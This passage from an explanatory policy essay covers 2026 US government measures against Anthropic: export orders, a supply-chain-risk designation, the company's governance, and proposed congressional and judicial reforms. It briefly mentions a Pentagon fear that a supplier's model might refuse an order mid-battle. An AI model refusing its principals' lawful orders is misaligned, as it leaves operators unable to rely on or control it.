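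Foreign business didn't protect Anthropic from that order either. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) quotes the order as covering foreign nationals "whether inside or outside the United States". The suspension reportedly surprised even close intelligence allies. Government agencies, banks and other businesses in Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand lost access, according to *U.S. Export Controls on AI Models Escalate*. Foreign customers can complain to the US government, as it complained to the British government on behalf of Apple's users, but they can't license the export of an American model.

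To move abroad entirely, an AI company would need to take its chips, its trained models and the people who understand them, and Washington can restrict the export of the chips and models. Manus moved to Singapore but still had to undo its sale to Meta. Yandex's Dutch parent got out of Russia only by giving up the business there that had made it valuable.

### Owners nobody can outvote

VKontakte's other shareholders could remove Pavel Durov because he owned so little of the company. Anthropic's founders have much better protection. The company's filing to go public in October 2026 divided control between the Long-Term Benefit Trust and the seven co-founders. The trust, whose trustees may not directly hold Anthropic stock, elects a majority of the board. The co-founders own a company through which they hold a single share with 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else.

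An investor who wanted more military contracts therefore couldn't buy enough shares to make Anthropic drop its two bans. The company is also a public benefit corporation, which lets its directors weigh goals other than profit, so a shareholder would struggle to sue them for turning down a lucrative customer. Fortune (2026) reported before the share sale that a supermajority of investors could end the arrangement, though they would presumably now need the founders' votes. The founders lose their special vote if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days.

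None of this stops a government, which can give a company orders without any votes. Lutnick's June letter bound Anthropic regardless of who owned the company. The trust already existed then, and Anthropic still switched off both models within hours.

Concentrated control may even make a deal with the government easier. In a company with scattered owners, a chief executive who wanted to give officials a golden share might first have to persuade thousands of shareholders. At Anthropic, officials would mainly have to persuade the founders and the board. They could also pressure these few people personally, through investigations or threats of prosecution, as the Nazi regime did to Hugo Junkers.

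The same protection would shield founders with bad judgment. If Anthropic's leaders refused a request that the country urgently needed them to accept, ordinary shareholders could not replace them either.

### Laws that would make retaliation harder

Congress could protect suppliers by making retaliation slower, more expensive or more likely to fail in court. Anti-jawboning bills would do little for a company in Anthropic's position, because they concern speech. Changes to the powers officials used in 2026 would help more.

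The D.C. Circuit upheld Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk on a broad reading of "manipulate". Congress could narrow the definition by limiting that word to hidden or hostile interference. Requiring malice by the supplier, though, might make the law too narrow. In 2020 Russian hackers slipped malicious code into software updates from SolarWinds, an American company, and as many as 18,000 customers installed it. Because SolarWinds was a victim, such a law might have stopped agencies from excluding its products. A law that required a hostile act by anyone would cover SolarWinds but not a supplier that openly negotiates its terms.

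That definition wouldn't cover one of the Pentagon's real fears, that an honest supplier's model will refuse an order in the middle of a battle. But the Pentagon can deal with that by buying from someone else and forbidding its contractors to use the model in weapons. It doesn't need a label that discourages hospitals and banks from using the same product.

Congress could also require officials to warn a supplier and hear its answer before they act. Judge Lin found that the Fifth Amendment already required this in Anthropic's case, according to a CNN passage quoted in *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War* (CDR Salamander, 2026). A hearing would have let Anthropic rebut the Pentagon's first theory, that the company might switch Claude off remotely, before the label did any damage.

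A warning could be disastrous if spies had infiltrated a supplier, because they could erase the evidence or do their damage before anyone removed the software. Congress could meet this objection by letting an agency disconnect a product immediately and quietly, but requiring the agency to hear from the supplier before it publishes a label or tells other contractors to stop using the product. The agency would be safe in the meantime, and the supplier would avoid most of the commercial harm if the suspicion turned out to be wrong.

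Courts could also work faster. Judge Lin blocked the measures before her 17 days after Anthropic sued, but the D.C. Circuit took 200 days to rule on the other designation, which stayed in force throughout. A 30-day deadline for a first decision would reduce the damage from a bad designation and let the government rely on a good one sooner. But a short deadline might lead judges to defer even more to the executive. Before the D.C. Circuit ruled, Jessica Tillipman, an expert on procurement law, told FedScoop that the court's deference on national security was already Anthropic's biggest obstacle there.

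Reforming one statute would achieve little if officials could use another. *Anthropic Calls U.S. Order to Suspend Access to Fable 5* (2026) reports, for example, that the June order relied on export law rather than the statutory process Anthropic wanted for blocking models. Protection for suppliers would have to cover such orders too. The law could, for instance, let officials suspend a model immediately but have the suspension expire within days unless a judge extends it.

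Legislatures can also set limits on use themselves. In April 2024 the House of Representatives passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have stopped agencies from buying personal data that they would otherwise need a warrant to get. The Senate never voted on it. If it had become law, an all-lawful-uses contract would have ruled out much of the surveillance that worried Anthropic, whichever company supplied the model. Newsom's March order similarly directs California agencies to draft contract standards against unlawful surveillance for the state's own purchases.

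Limits set by legislators are more legitimate than a company's because voters can replace the legislators. They could also be dangerous. A ban on weapons that fire without human approval might leave a ship unable to stop a swarm of drones that arrives faster than its crew can react, and an enemy would not observe the ban. Legislators can write an exception for that case and revise it after hearing from the navy. They would find it harder to make sure that officials obey the limits in secret programs, where a supplier with engineers on the project may be the only outsider who could notice a breach.

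A president would have to sign these limits on his own power, or two-thirds of each house of Congress would have to override his veto. Congress's best chance may be to include them in the annual defense authorization act, which presidents are reluctant to veto because it also covers soldiers' pay. Trump vetoed that act in December 2020, and Congress overrode him within ten days.
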